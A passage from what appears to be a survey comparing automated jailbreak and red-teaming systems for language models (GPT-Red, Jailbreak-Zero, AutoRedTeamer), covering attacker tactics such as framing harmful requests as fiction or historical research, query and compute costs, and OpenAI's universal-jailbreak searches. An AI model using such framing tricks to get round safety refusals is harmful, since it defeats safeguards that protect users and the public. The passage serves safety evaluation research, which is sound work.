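| GPT-Red | Goals, rules and simulated tasks | The attacker's, and the targets' for self-play | Similar to reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model | A limited number per attack |

All of these systems use some human knowledge. Jailbreak-Zero's prompt contains no jailbreak tactics, but its attacker often presents requests as fiction or historical research. These are familiar human tricks, which it probably learned from its training data. Jailbreak-Zero's success therefore depends on a capable attacker that does not refuse to write attacks. AutoRedTeamer depends less on what its attacker learned in training, because it can add attack methods from new papers.

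The number of queries to the target is a poor measure of the total resources a method uses. Testing 200 HarmBench requests with Jailbreak-Zero takes at most 6,000 queries to the target, but also 200,000 attacks and two million answers from the surrogates. Jailbreak-Zero therefore suits an outside tester who has plenty of computing power but limited access to a commercial model, while AutoRedTeamer suits one who has little computing power and little access.

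OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and describes it as the largest published training run devoted to safety, but reports its compute only in comparison with other training runs. As an indication of the company's resources, OpenAI also reports that it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The same work would take a single Nvidia A100 about 80 years.
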